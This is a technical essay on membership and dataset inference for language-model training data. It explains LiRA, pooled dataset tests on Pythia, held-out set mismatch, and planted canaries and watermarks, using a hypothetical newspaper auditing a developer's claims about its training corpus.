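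Training on less data did not always raise the AUC. Among models with 140 million weights trained for one pass over their data, the AUC peaked at 0.753 for about a million texts and was below 0.70 for both the smallest and the largest datasets. A single pass over 50,000 texts probably involves too few steps for the model to learn much about any of them. Duan and colleagues saw a similar pattern in Pythia, where the AUC rose early in training and then fell.

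Texts were easier to detect if they were longer or if the model trained on them near the end of the run. Removing near-duplicates from C4 made almost no difference to the AUC (0.683 before and 0.680 after), though this removed only about 4% of the texts.

Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts most exposed to LiRA, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each, and measured the probability it assigned to the next 50. Among these texts, they found no correlation between how exposed a text was to LiRA and how likely the model was to recite it. So if Fernhill's model can't continue an article word for word, the newspaper learns little about whether LiRA would flag that article.

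### Why one text leaves so little behind

*Dataset Inference* (Maini, Yaghini and Papernot, 2021) proves that in a very simple model, a single example gets harder to detect as the training set grows. The model sorts inputs into two classes. Each input has some features that reveal its class, plus $D$ features of random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The model has one weight per feature, and training passes over the data once, adding each example to the weights, with the signs reversed for one class.

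After training on $m$ examples, the weights contain the noise from all of them. To test an example, the checker measures how confidently the model puts it in the correct class. A member gets a boost, because the model multiplies the example's noise by a copy of the same noise in the weights. This adds $D\sigma^2$ on average. But the noise from the other examples also pushes the result up or down at random, with a standard deviation of about $\sigma^2\sqrt{mD}$. The size of the boost relative to the random variation is

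$$\frac{D\sigma^2}{\sigma^2\sqrt{mD}} = \sqrt{\frac{D}{m}}$$

so the boost stays the same as the training set grows, but the variation around it increases. The AUC is therefore

$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{D}{2m}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. With 900 noise features, the AUC is 0.62 for 5,000 examples, 0.54 for 50,000 and 0.504 for 5 million. As $m$ goes to infinity, it falls to 0.5. (For 50,000 examples the paper gives a success rate of 0.526, which is about what this model implies for the accuracy of yes-or-no decisions with the best cut-off.)

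A language model is much more complicated than this, and its training doesn't simply add texts to the weights. But the theorem does show how a test can fail even when every example changes the weights by the same amount. It also suggests that the test's success depends on the ratio of $D$ to $m$, the number of weights that can hold noise for each training example.

Experiments with language models point to a similar ratio. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much small models can store by training them on random strings of tokens. Random strings have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorizing them. Morris and colleagues compressed the strings using the model's predictions and counted the bits saved. As they added more strings to the training data, the total saved rose and then levelled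 off at about 3.6 bits per weight.

They then trained models on 64-token snippets of web text and tried to detect members from the loss alone, without reference models. They scored the test by F1, which combines the share of members it catches with the share of its accusations that are right. Guessing scores 0.5. From small models they worked out a formula for F1, and used it to predict the results for larger ones. In this table, the number of tokens per weight follows from the number of snippets they used:

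| Training tokens per weight | Predicted F1 | Measured F1, 124 million weights | Measured F1, 1.56 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.980 | 0.959 |
| 3.2 | 0.75 | 0.657 | 0.711 |
| 7.0 | 0.55 | 0.534 | 0.546 |

The middle predictions were four and nine points too high, but models of very different sizes gave similar results when trained on the same amount of data per weight. The loss test was already close to guessing at seven tokens per weight. Morris and colleagues conclude that the test fails on the average text in models trained on 100 or more tokens per weight, which they say includes all contemporary language models.

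Hayes and colleagues tested models trained on 20 tokens per weight, and LiRA still reached AUCs between 0.55 and 0.70. This supports the idea that using reference models picks up something that the loss alone misses, although the C4 texts were also several times longer than 64 tokens, which gave the test more evidence per text.

Fernhill's model has 7 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens, about 43 per weight. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could store about 25 billion bits. That is 63 bits for each of the 400 million documents, or roughly eight typed characters. Those 63 bits would lower the average loss on a 750-token document by about 0.06, which is small compared with the usual difference between an easy page and a hard one.

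Even 63 bits is probably too high an average. Morris and colleagues found that once a model's capacity is full, it starts to rely on patterns that many texts share and memorizes less about individual ones. They measured capacity on models with at most 20 million weights, so the figure for Fernhill is an extrapolation. Individual documents can also differ from the average. One that appears many times in the corpus could take up far more capacity, leaving less for most others.

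### What a flag is worth

An AUC of 0.70 may sound respectable, but a newspaper that wants to accuse Fernhill needs to know how much to believe a flag on one article. This can be estimated by assuming that LiRA's scores follow a normal distribution for members and another for non-members, with the same spread. (This is an assumption about scores across many texts. The bell curves inside LiRA describe the losses on a single text.)

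Under this assumption, the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is

$$d = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC})$$

For an AUC of 0.70, $d$ is 0.74. A false positive rate of 1% requires a cut-off 2.33 standard deviations above the non-members' average, which is 1.58 above the members' average. About 5.7% of members score above the cut-off, so a member is 5.7 times as likely to be flagged as a non-member. A flag therefore raises even odds of membership to 5.7 to 1, or a probability of about 85%.

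| AUC | Members flagged at a 1% false positive rate | Probability of membership after a flag, starting from 50% | Probability after no flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 (about the best result after one pass) | 5.7% | 85% | 48.8% |
| 0.553 (the largest model) | 1.6% | 62% | 49.8% |

The last column matters most for an exclusion claim. If LiRA doesn't flag an article, the newspaper learns almost nothing, because the test misses at least 94% of members.

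Assuming even odds that a document was in the training data also favors the test. In the earlier example, Fernhill secretly used 10 of the newspaper's 10,000 articles, and a test with an AUC of 0.70 would more likely than not miss all 10.

#### Checking the assumption

Hayes and colleagues ran another experiment that lets us compare this kind of estimate with real detection rates. They trained 127 copies of a model with 302 million weights on the same 500,000 or so texts, changing only the random seed that sets the order of the data. Then they ran LiRA on each copy with the same reference models. The average AUC was 0.752. Under the normal assumption, LiRA should then catch 13.8% of members at a false positive rate of 2%.

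At that rate, LiRA flagged each of 18.4% of the members in 52 to 75 of the 127 copies, which is statistically indistinguishable from flipping a coin. It flagged each of another 21.4% in at least 35 copies, though the results were less evenly split. Even if every text in these two groups was flagged in the fewest copies its group allows, they alone put the average detection rate at 13.4% or more, so the true rate is close to the estimate or above it.

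The assumption of two normal distributions with equal spread is less reliable at lower false positive rates. Under that assumption, a higher AUC would always mean more members caught at a given false positive rate. But after the 44-million-weight model's second training pass, LiRA's AUC rose from 0.628 to 0.744, while it caught fewer members at very low false positive rates than after the first pass. The figures of 5.7% and 1.6% are therefore best read as rough estimates.

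At a false positive rate of 0.1%, about 15% of LiRA's correct flags were on texts whose verdicts were no more stable than a coin toss. Hayes and colleagues argue that a correct flag of this kind isn't reliable evidence about the text, because training again on the same data could easily have reversed it. A newspaper would therefore learn more from the likelihood ratio than from a bare "flagged" or "not flagged", since the ratio would at least show whether an article had barely passed the cut-off or was far beyond it.

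### What an attested recipe changes

LiRA assumes that the checker knows how the developer trained the target, but outsiders usually don't. Fernhill's attested record helps with this. If Fernhill publishes its training code, the checker can use the hash to confirm that it is the code in the record, and use the seeds to recover the starting weights and the order of the documents. The checker could then keep the recorded order in every reference model. Since changing the order alone can reverse a verdict, this might narrow the bell curves and make the test more accurate.

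The data would be harder to reproduce. The checker could use a hash to confirm a document but couldn't recover the document from it, so they would have to download the corpus again. Many web pages will have changed or disappeared since Fernhill collected them.

The newspaper could test its whole archive with one set of models by adding each article to the declared corpus of a random half of them. But 128 reference models would still cost about 128 times as much as Fernhill's original run. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (2026) describes a cheaper "offline" form of LiRA that uses only models trained without the text. The newspaper could train these on the declared corpus before deciding which articles to test, and other publishers could use them too. But in the experiments by Hayes and colleagues, offline LiRA did worse than the offline form of a rival attack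 called RMIA, which compares the text's loss with the losses on other texts. RMIA also did better with few reference models. With eight, its AUC on the 140-million-weight model was 0.643, against 0.594 for LiRA. Even eight full training runs would be too expensive for a newspaper.

Using the attested recipe also makes the test less independent of the record. Suppose that Fernhill left the newspaper's article out but secretly trained on a rival's report of the same event. The reference models follow the declared recipe, so they would train on neither text unless the checker added the article. Fernhill's model might then predict the article better than any reference model that hadn't trained on it, and LiRA could flag the article as a member. The record would indeed be wrong, but LiRA would have identified the wrong document. To find out how often this happens, the checker would need similar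 articles that Fernhill certainly didn't use, and the attested recipe doesn't supply those.

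## Testing a whole dataset: dataset inference on the Pile

The newspaper learns almost nothing from a test on one article, but it has 10,000 of them. If Fernhill trained on all of them, the loss on each should be slightly lower than it would otherwise have been. Incidental differences in how easy the articles are to predict largely cancel in an average. Dataset inference averages the weak scores for a suspect collection and compares the result with the average for a held-out set.

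### How many texts it takes

Suppose again that members' and non-members' scores follow two equally wide normal distributions, with averages $d$ standard deviations apart. The difference between the averages of two groups of $n$ texts then varies by chance with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/n}$. To keep false positives at 5%, the checker has to demand a difference of at least 1.645 times that amount. For an 80% chance of passing when the developer did use the collection (a "power" of 80%), the true difference has to be larger still, by another 0.842 times that amount:

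$$d = (1.645 + 0.842)\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}} \quad\text{so}\quad n \approx \frac{12.37}{d^2}$$

The AUC for a single text fixes $d$, and therefore how many texts the checker needs.

| AUC for one text | $d$ | Texts needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.035 | about 9,840 |
| 0.52 | 0.071 | about 2,450 |
| 0.55 | 0.178 | about 390 |
| 0.60 | 0.358 | about 96 |
| 0.70 | 0.742 | about 22 |

Most of the attacks that Duan and colleagues ran on the Pile scored between 0.51 and 0.52. That is too weak to tell whether a single article was in the training data, but it could be enough to test an archive of a few thousand articles.

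The calculation assumes that the developer used the whole collection. If Fernhill used only half of the articles, the average difference halves and the newspaper needs four times as many articles to detect it. In the earlier example, Fernhill used 10 articles out of 10,000, which shrinks the average difference by a factor of 1,000 and makes it too small for pooling to detect.

In their 2021 paper, Maini and colleagues also proved that dataset inference can succeed however large the training set is. In their simple classifier with $D$ noise features, the boost to one training example is about $\sqrt{D/m}$ times the random variation, where $m$ is the number of training examples. Averaging over all $m$ examples divides the variation by $\sqrt{m}$, so the ratio no longer depends on $m$. This result assumes that the owner tests the entire training set. For an archive of $k$ articles, the same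 reasoning gives a ratio of about $\sqrt{kD/m}$, so a small archive gets harder to detect as the rest of the corpus grows.

### The procedure and its results on Pythia

Maini and colleagues adapted dataset inference to language models in 2024. They imagine an author who suspects a developer and goes to an arbiter, such as a court, that can obtain the model's loss on any text. The test then has four steps:

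1. The author supplies a suspect set of published texts and a held-out set of similar texts that the developer could not have seen. The arbiter splits each set at random into halves A and B.
2. The arbiter computes 52 membership scores for every text in the A halves. They include loss, zlib, Min-K% and comparisons with altered copies and with other models, and many of them overlap.
3. A linear model learns how to weight the 52 scores so that the total best separates the suspect texts in A from the held-out ones.
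4. The arbiter applies those weights to the B halves, which gives one number per text. A t-test, which compares the gap between two averages with the gap that chance would usually produce, then gives a p-value.

With 52 scores, some linear combination can always separate the texts the model was fitted on, so only a test on fresh texts can show whether the separation is real. Maini and colleagues used many scores because no single score worked on every dataset. For example, comparisons with altered copies helped on general web pages, but on another collection of web text the linear model relied on the loss.

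"LLM Dataset Inference" tested Pythia models on 20 parts of the Pile, with 1,000 training texts and 1,000 validation texts from each. For the largest model, with 12 billion weights, the p-value was below 0.1 on every part and often as low as $10^{-30}$. About 100 texts were enough for more than half of the parts. Comparing two halves of a validation set, neither of which Pythia had trained on, gave a p-value above 0.5 every time.

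That second result is less reassuring than it sounds. Maini and colleagues repeated each test with ten random splits and combined the p-values as

$$p_{\text{combined}} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{10}(1 - p_i)$$

This rule is cautious because the combined p-value can't be smaller than the largest of the ten. Ten p-values of 0.01 combine to 0.096, and ten of 0.07 combine to 0.52. So if the paper used the rule here too, a value above 0.5 could come from ten results that are each suspicious. These comparisons also used only 500 texts per group, and the two groups were random halves of the same set, which is a better match than an author is likely to have.

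A threshold of 0.1 is weak for an accusation. At that threshold, a valid test wrongly flags an unused collection one time in ten, so a checker who ran 20 independent tests on unused collections would expect two false positives and have an 88% chance of at least one. Dividing the threshold by the number of tests corrects for this and gives 0.005. The results near $10^{-30}$ are far below the corrected threshold, but a result just under 0.1 would fail it.

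### From paragraphs to collections

Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, measured how the AUC changes as the tested unit grows. They used ten scores, cut documents into paragraphs that fit the model's input limit, and pooled the paragraph scores. These are their results for the Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights, which is close to the size of Fernhill's:

| Unit tested | Research papers (arXiv) | Hacker News discussions | Wikipedia |
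|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph | 0.528 | 0.511 | 0.523 |
| Document | 0.697 | 0.513 | 0.560 |
| Collection of 500 documents | 0.943 | 0.709 | 0.844 |

The arXiv papers benefit from being long, since each one supplies several paragraphs to pool.

The gains are smaller than the formula predicts. Given Wikipedia's document-level AUC of 0.560, it predicts an AUC above 0.999 for collections of 500 documents, but Puerto and colleagues measured 0.844. The comparison is rough because the scoring differs somewhat between documents and collections, but the sample sizes in the first table are probably too low for real text. Results also varied widely between runs. The Hacker News figure is an average over five runs with a standard deviation of 0.34, which is possible only if at least one run scored below 0.5, meaning it tended to rank unused collections above used ones.

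Pooling helped little where the paragraph scores were close to guessing. Pooling 500 documents gave an AUC of 0.50 for GitHub and 0.55 for both court opinions and general web pages. Web pages matter most for Fernhill, and other evidence about them is mixed. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, ran the procedure of Maini and colleagues on 2,000 texts from each of four parts of the Pile. It was correct for three parts with every Pythia model they tried, from 0.4 to 6.9 billion weights, but never detected training on the web pages. Maini and colleagues detected it with a larger model.

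Puerto and colleagues also gave their method 1,000 known members to learn from, which an outsider in a dispute wouldn't normally have.

A good reference model reduces the number of texts dramatically. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, repeated the 50-billion-token mid-training stage of the OLMo 2 model with 1 billion weights. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, and tossed a coin to decide which document of each pair to insert into the data. The official run saw the same data in the same order apart from the insertions, so it could serve as a reference model. For documents inserted once, comparing the two models gave an AUC of 0.767, and 13 pairs were enough for 80% power at the 5% level. (The formula above gives 12.)

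The test needed 14 pairs when the reference model was trained on the same data in a different order, and 87 when it was the published checkpoint from just before the stage. Scores that used no reference model stayed within 0.07 of guessing. Fernhill has kept its checkpoints private and nobody else has trained a near-copy of its model, so an outsider's situation would be closer to having no reference model.

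### The held-out set has to match

All of these tests assume that a model trained on neither set would give both the same average score. Pooling reduces random error but not a systematic difference between the sets, so if they differ in this way, a larger sample makes the wrong answer look more certain.

The linear model adds to the danger because it can give a score a negative weight, which lets it use any difference it finds between the two sets, even one opposite to the effect of training. A small p-value therefore means that the two sets differ, but the checker needs another reason to believe that training caused the difference.

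A membership test can separate two sets of text simply because their content differs. In *WildTrace* (2026), a test separated mathematics tasks from question-answering tasks with an AUC of 0.95, although the model had trained on neither. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) reports a test on twelve literary sentences that OLMo 2 had trained on. Plain loss scored 0.83 when the non-members were the same sentences with one word changed, and 0.94 when they were newly written modern sentences.

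Dataset inference can also give false positives when the held-out set is a dataset's official test split. OLMo 2 did not train on the training questions of two well-known benchmarks, MMLU and DROP. But when Zarzecki and colleagues used the benchmarks' test questions as the held-out set, dataset inference wrongly identified both sets of training questions as part of OLMo 2's training data, at all three model sizes they tried. They suspect this happened because the training and test questions differ in difficulty or style.

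Even a random split can fail if the checker counts passages from the same post as separate texts. Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, shuffled 1,400 posts by one blogger and trained a Pythia model further on 450 of them. They then compared two groups of the remaining posts, neither of which the model had seen. The p-value was 0.002 with five passages from each post and below 0.001 with ten or more, so the test wrongly identified unseen posts as training data in each case.

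Zhao and colleagues attribute this to differences in topic between posts. But random shuffling shouldn't favour either group on average, and a fuller explanation is probably that the t-test treats passages from the same post as independent. If each post supplies 25 passages and scores within a post have a correlation of 0.1, then 1,000 passages carry about as much information as 294 independent ones. A newspaper should count articles, or even groups of articles on the same story, instead of passages.

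#### Replacing or correcting the held-out set

Zhao and colleagues propose generating the held-out set. They train a language model on some of the author's passages, then use it to write new endings for others. The real endings become the suspect set and the generated ones the held-out set. Since generated text still differs slightly from real text, they train two classifiers to tell the real endings from the generated ones. One uses only the text, and the other also uses the suspect model's membership scores. If the second does better, the scores must contain information that isn't in the text.

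On 16 parts of the Pile, dataset inference gave p-values below 0.05 for every set of training texts and above 0.05 for every unused set. But four of the 16 unused sets had p-values between 0.06 and 0.09, so a threshold of 0.1 would have wrongly identified them as training data.

The method also needs a lot of text. When Zarzecki and colleagues trained the generator on 2,000 texts, a classifier could tell real endings from generated ones with an AUC of about 0.8 to 0.9, and only 12 of 32 verdicts were right. With generators trained on nearly all of each part of the Pile, 23 of 32 were right. An archive of 10,000 articles is much closer in size to the set of 2,000 texts.

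Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, tries to measure the mismatch and subtract it. He trains a simple classifier to separate suspect from reference texts using the model's internal activity at each layer. For a baseline, he splits some of the reference texts by a surface feature and measures how well the same kind of classifier separates the two groups. On matched texts from two parts of the Pile, with two small Pythia models, the corrected test found no sign of training in any of four attempts, although the models had been trained on the suspect texts.

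The correction also adds noise. In a separate test on a model with known contamination, the baseline varied 1.3 to 1.6 times as much as the chance variation in the test. When Braun allowed for this, one result's p-value rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745. According to Braun, only a random split made before training guarantees an exact match, and that requires control of the training.

### Drafts, and text that leads to other text

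Maini and colleagues suggest unpublished drafts as a natural held-out set. An author often writes several versions of a chapter and publishes one, so a developer who scraped the web could have seen only the published version.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, raise two objections. First, a final version is usually more polished and complete than a draft, so a model might predict it better even if it was trained on neither. Second, publishing a text changes what other people write, and the developer may have trained the model on their writing. This second problem would remain even if the author chose at random which version to publish.

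They illustrate this with Harry Potter. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random from a list that also contained "Leo Osborne", and a developer removed every excerpt of the books from its training data. The model would still predict the published text better than the same text with "Leo Osborne" in its place, because it learned about Harry Potter from encyclopedia articles, reviews and fan sites. A fair comparison would require rewriting all of those with the other name and training the model again.

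Banaei and colleagues found that inserting some arXiv papers into the training data also lowered the loss on arXiv papers they had not inserted, by 0.042 per token. The loss on an inserted paper fell by only 0.023 more than the loss on its matched partner. A checker who compared only the two models' losses on the uninserted papers could easily have mistaken the effect of training on related papers for training on the papers themselves.

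Rivals' reports that quote the newspaper's published articles could make those articles look like members in the same way, but not its drafts, which nobody quoted. One response is to compare texts from just before and just after Fernhill's data collection ended, which reduces differences in date and style. But Zhang and colleagues point out that a developer may have copied a site many months before the official cut-off. The suspect articles would then all be non-members, even if the developer had used the site's older archive. They prefer to plant random strings that nobody would quote, which makes it possible to prove a limit on false positives.

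Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models*, propose a test for customers who can see only a model's text output. They fine-tune the model on part of the suspect collection and measure how much its answers change on the rest, expecting a larger change if the model has already trained on the collection. The test reached an AUC of 0.979 on the Pythia model with 410 million weights. It still relies on comparing the change with the change on a collection the model has never seen, so the same objections about matching apply.

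### A held-out set drawn by the training code

An attested run could make the random split that Braun asks for. The design below is reasoning from his requirement, not a published result.

Fernhill would first publish the hashes of its whole corpus. A public lottery held afterwards would fix a seed, so Fernhill couldn't try many seeds and keep a convenient one. The training code would use the seed to set aside one document in 1,000, or about 400,000, and train on the rest. The record would list the two groups separately. After training, anyone could download pages from both groups, confirm them by hash, and compare the model's average loss on the two groups.

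Some pages will have changed or disappeared, but pages were assigned to the two groups at random, so this should affect both about equally. With all 400,000 held-out pages and the same number from the other group, the formula gives 80% power at an AUC of only 0.502. Scoring them would take less than a thousandth of the computation used in the original training run.

The split would also answer the objection about influence. Both groups were already public when the code divided them, so other websites had the same opportunity to quote pages from either. Near-copies of pages in the training data would weaken the test but wouldn't bias it towards either group.

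The comparison could support the inclusion claim. If Fernhill's declared documents had no part in training, the two groups should have the same average loss. A checker could repeat the comparison for each source to see whether Fernhill had skipped, say, all the medical pages. But a gap wouldn't show that it used every page. If Fernhill had used 80% of them, the gap would be about 80% of its full size, and the checker wouldn't know what the full size should be.

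It would help the newspaper much less. If the archive never passed through the attested code, the code can't have held out a random part of it, and the held-out web pages are too different from news articles to stand in for them. The comparison also doesn't test whether the declared data is complete, because undeclared text would tend to affect the loss on both groups similarly.

The test would also depend on the code whose record it is meant to check. Code written to deceive could put unusually difficult pages in the held-out set, which would create a gap even if the model had never trained on the other pages. An outsider could detect this by repeating the draw from the seed and the hashes, or by scoring both groups with an unrelated model, which should show no gap unless it had trained on one group more than the other. The outsider would still have to trust that the code kept the held-out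 pages out of training. If the model had trained on them, the gap would shrink, and an accurate inclusion claim might look false.

### Why a null result does not establish exclusion

Suppose the newspaper somehow finds a perfectly matched held-out set, tests 1,000 articles against 1,000 held-out texts, and gets a p-value of 0.4. This is only weak evidence that Fernhill didn't use the archive, though Fernhill would like to present it as proof. If the AUC for one article is 0.52, a test of this size at the 5% level detects full use of the archive only 48% of the time. A newspaper that initially saw a 50% chance that Fernhill used the archive should lower it to about 36% after a null result. At an AUC of 0.51, the power is 20%, and the chance falls only to 46%.

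Dataset inference often misses training that did happen. Zarzecki and colleagues applied it to seven medical language models and failed to detect that all seven had been trained on one set of medical exam questions. Braun tested a model whose developers had put questions from a reasoning benchmark into its training data 50 times. He had a true random split for comparison but found nothing statistically significant. He calls a null result weak evidence that a model wasn't trained on the data.

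A null result would mean more if the checker knew how much training on the articles would lower their loss. The random split could provide an estimate if Fernhill's declared corpus includes other newspapers. Suppose articles from those newspapers had a loss 0.02 lower than matching held-out articles. If the newspaper's own test then showed that any difference was almost certainly below 0.005, Fernhill probably didn't use the newspaper's whole archive in the same way. It could still have used a tenth of the archive, or paraphrased the articles first.

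*Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* (Shetty, Haque and colleagues, 2026) presents PRISM, a test that instead starts by assuming that the developer used the collection and looks for evidence against it. PRISM compares the developer's model with a reference model known not to have trained on the collection. Two models that haven't trained on a set of texts tend to rank them similarly by how hard they are to predict, and training on the texts changes the ranking. On Wikipedia texts that neither had trained on, the rankings of two Pythia models had a correlation of 0.84. The correlation fell to 0.25 after one of them trained on another six billion tokens that included those texts.

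Shetty and colleagues build a third model to decide what counts as close agreement. They fine-tune the reference on the suspect collection while also training it to imitate the target, so that it approximates the target as it would be if it had trained on the collection. If the target's ranking agrees significantly better with the clean reference than with this third model, they conclude that the target never trained on the collection. They report that PRISM ruled out training on every unused dataset they tested, never ruled it out for a dataset the model had used, and can work with as few as 100 documents.

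This is the right kind of test for an exclusion claim, but it works only if training disturbed the ranking. The drop from 0.84 to 0.25 came from a model with only 410 million weights and a large amount of further training. One pass over the newspaper's archive, among 400 million other documents, would probably disturb the ranking much less, and PRISM might then clear a model that had trained on every article. The newspaper would also need a capable reference model known not to have trained on its archive, which is hard to find when the articles have been on the web for years.

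## Planting random strings: a test with a known false positive rate

If the newspaper takes Fernhill to court, it will have to say how often its test would flag a developer who had never used the articles. Zhang and colleagues argue that this false positive rate can't be established for ordinary membership inference, but can be for a test that uses a string drawn at random before training.

### Why the error rate of an ordinary test is unknown

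Suppose Fernhill collected an article $x$ along with the rest of its data $D$, then deleted it before training. The false positive rate is the probability that the test flags the article anyway:

$$\text{FPR} = \Pr_{f \sim \text{Train}(D \setminus \{x\})}\left[\text{the test flags } x \text{ in } f\right]$$

Here $f$ stands for any model that training on $D$ without $x$ could have produced. To estimate this probability, the newspaper would have to train many such models, but it doesn't have $D$ and couldn't afford the training if it did.

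Checkers usually estimate the false positive rate by running the test on other texts that the model can't have seen and counting how many it flags. But the newspaper needs to know how often the test would flag its own text across many models that never trained on it, and results from one model on other texts don't measure that.

Zhang and colleagues show the difference with a "bad" model. In this example, half of all models that never trained on $x$ have a loss of 0 on it, and the other half have a loss of 1. On every other unseen text, the loss is 1. The newspaper flags any text with a loss below 0.5, tests this rule on 10,000 other unseen texts, and gets no flags. It reports a false positive rate of zero, but the true rate for its own article, $x$, is 50%. Testing more texts wouldn't help, because there is only one Fernhill model to test them on.

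Real articles are rarely this strange, but a rival's report of the same event could have a milder version of the same effect.

### Ranking a string among its alternatives

Making the text random removes the need to sample models. For example, a news site could attach a random nine-digit identifier, such as 456-844-200, to an article before publishing it. Planted strings like this are called canaries. After training, the checker computes the model's loss on the canary and on other identifiers the site could have drawn instead, then ranks them all from lowest loss to highest.

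Let $N$ be the number of possible strings, including the real one. If the checker accuses the developer whenever the real string is among the $k$ with the lowest loss, then Lemma 1 of the paper states that

$$\text{FPR} \le \frac{k}{N}$$

For the proof, suppose a model's training did not depend on the draw. Its losses put the $N$ strings in a fixed order, and at most $k$ of them can occupy the first $k$ places. The draw was equally likely to pick any of the $N$ strings, so the chance that it picked one in the first $k$ places is at most $k/N$. This bound holds for every such model, so it also holds on average over all the models that training could have produced.

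If the real string has the lowest loss of the 1,000, the p-value is therefore 0.001. A model could have an unusually low loss on one of the strings without having trained on it, but this would cause a false accusation only if the site had happened to draw that string, which has a probability of 1 in 1,000.

Several weak results can add up to a strong one. Suppose the checker plants 50 canaries, each drawn from its own set of 1,000, and 35 of them rank in the better half of their sets. Without any influence from the canaries, each would have at most a 50% chance of doing so, and the p-value is

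$$\sum_{i=35}^{50} \binom{50}{i} \frac{1}{2^{50}} \approx 0.003$$

None of the 50 planted strings has to rank first. The calculation is valid even if the model's losses on different strings are related, because the 50 draws were independent.

The lemma requires that the text be drawn truly at random and that the model couldn't have learned it in some other way. Most meaningful text fails the second condition, as the Harry Potter example showed. A string like "vR8xJ4tG-603d", which Zhang and colleagues hide in the code of a web page in their example, is likely to meet it because hardly anyone will quote the string.

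In a dispute, the newspaper must also prove that it drew the string before it saw the model. Otherwise it could search for a string with a low loss and pretend to have planted it. To prove the timing, it can publish a hash of the full list and the draw before training starts.

### Planting strings in Fernhill's corpus

Suppose a regulator may add documents to Fernhill's declared corpus. It could apply the lemma as follows:

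1. For each of 50 canaries, the regulator generates 1,000 random strings and draws one.
2. It publishes a hash of all the strings and draws, but keeps the alternatives secret. If they got into the training data, the model could learn them too, and the canaries would no longer stand out.
3. It puts each canary into several otherwise ordinary documents. Fernhill adds these to the corpus, and the attested record lists their hashes.
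4. After training, the regulator computes the losses with the final weights, counts the canaries in the better half of their sets, and releases the full list so that anyone can repeat the test.

If 35 or more canaries pass, the regulator has good evidence that the documents containing them influenced the weights. This supports the inclusion claim for those documents without relying on the hardware's signature. It also shows that Fernhill didn't release a model it had finished before the draw, though Fernhill could have taken an old model and trained it a little further on the canaries.

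This doesn't show that Fernhill trained on the other 400 million documents. Random strings are easy to spot, so Fernhill could train on the regulator's documents and skip a tenth of the rest. The regulator could instead attach canaries to documents already in the corpus. Suppose it puts 100 canaries into 100 randomly chosen portions, with enough copies of each to guarantee a visible trace. If Fernhill skips 5% of the corpus without knowing where the canaries are, the chance that it skips none of them is $0.95^{100}$, or 0.6%. This calculation doesn't apply if Fernhill can recognize the canaries.

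### How many copies a model needs

The lemma limits the rate of false accusations, but it doesn't determine how often the test detects training that did happen. That depends mostly on how many copies of a string the model was trained on.

Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, found a natural experiment in BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights trained on about 341 billion tokens. Its training data included posts from a question-and-answer site that contain hashes, which look like random strings. The researchers compared BLOOM's loss on these hashes with its loss on random strings of the same length. At a false positive rate of 5%, the test reliably detected hashes that occurred more than 90 times.

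Length mattered too, because an average over more tokens varies less by chance. The average for a 128-character hash could be ten standard deviations below that of the random strings after 12 occurrences, while 32-character hashes gave strong results only after more than 100. Two long hashes gave weak results despite many occurrences, which were concentrated in the same document. A verifier should therefore spread the copies over many documents.

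BLOOM is 25 times as large as Fernhill's model, and larger models memorize more. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) provides a closer match. The researchers trained a model with 8 billion weights on 500 billion tokens. They inserted book passages and invented biographies, choosing at random how many copies of each to include, and compared them with texts they had randomly left out. The table gives their AUCs for plain loss. The chance of a pass is calculated from those AUCs, again assuming two equally wide normal distributions.

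| Copies of each text | AUC, book passages | Chance that at least 35 of 50 pass | AUC, biographies | Chance that at least 35 of 50 pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.539 | 3% | 0.538 | 3% |
| 4 | 0.556 | 6% | 0.652 | 62% |
| 16 | 0.732 | 98% | 0.897 | over 99% |
| 64 | 0.996 | over 99% | 1.0 | over 99% |

Random strings may behave differently from prose, so these are rough guides for Fernhill. Canaries that each appear once can still work if there are enough of them. At an AUC of 0.539, about 1,000 of them would give an 80% chance of a p-value of 0.003 or lower. That is not many more than the 800 insertions in a test with 50 canaries and 16 copies of each.

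Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, compared kinds of canary in a model with 1.5 billion weights trained on 210 billion tokens. They added short canaries to the ends of conversations. Canaries made of random tokens were clearly detectable only with 16 copies, while those made of a rare token, one that hardly occurs elsewhere, worked to some extent even with one or four copies.

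Fernhill would have little reason to object that canaries would harm its model. Bordt and Pawelczyk ran ten experiments in a single training run, changing 1.8% of the data, and the model still answered 55.2% of a set of benchmark questions correctly, compared with 55.5% for an almost identical model trained without the changes. Fifty canaries with 16 copies each would affect only 800 of Fernhill's 400 million documents.

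### Marks that are harder to remove

A developer who can tell canaries from real data can filter them out before training. *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models* (2026) raises this problem for models trained on DNA. Watermarks are meant to avoid the problem by hiding the random choice in ordinary wording. In a common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, differently at each position, and a language model rewrites the text with a slight preference for green words.

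Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025), in *STAMP Your Content*, rewrite each text several times with different keys, publish one version and keep the others private. If a model has a lower loss on the published versions than on the private ones, it probably trained on them. To test this, they further trained a Pythia model with 1 billion weights on 6.7 billion tokens that included four sets of exam questions. Each question appeared once, and each set made up less than 0.001% of the data. The p-values for the four sets ranged from 0.000007 to 0.0007. Dataset inference found only two of the four sets, even with unseen questions from the same exams for comparison.

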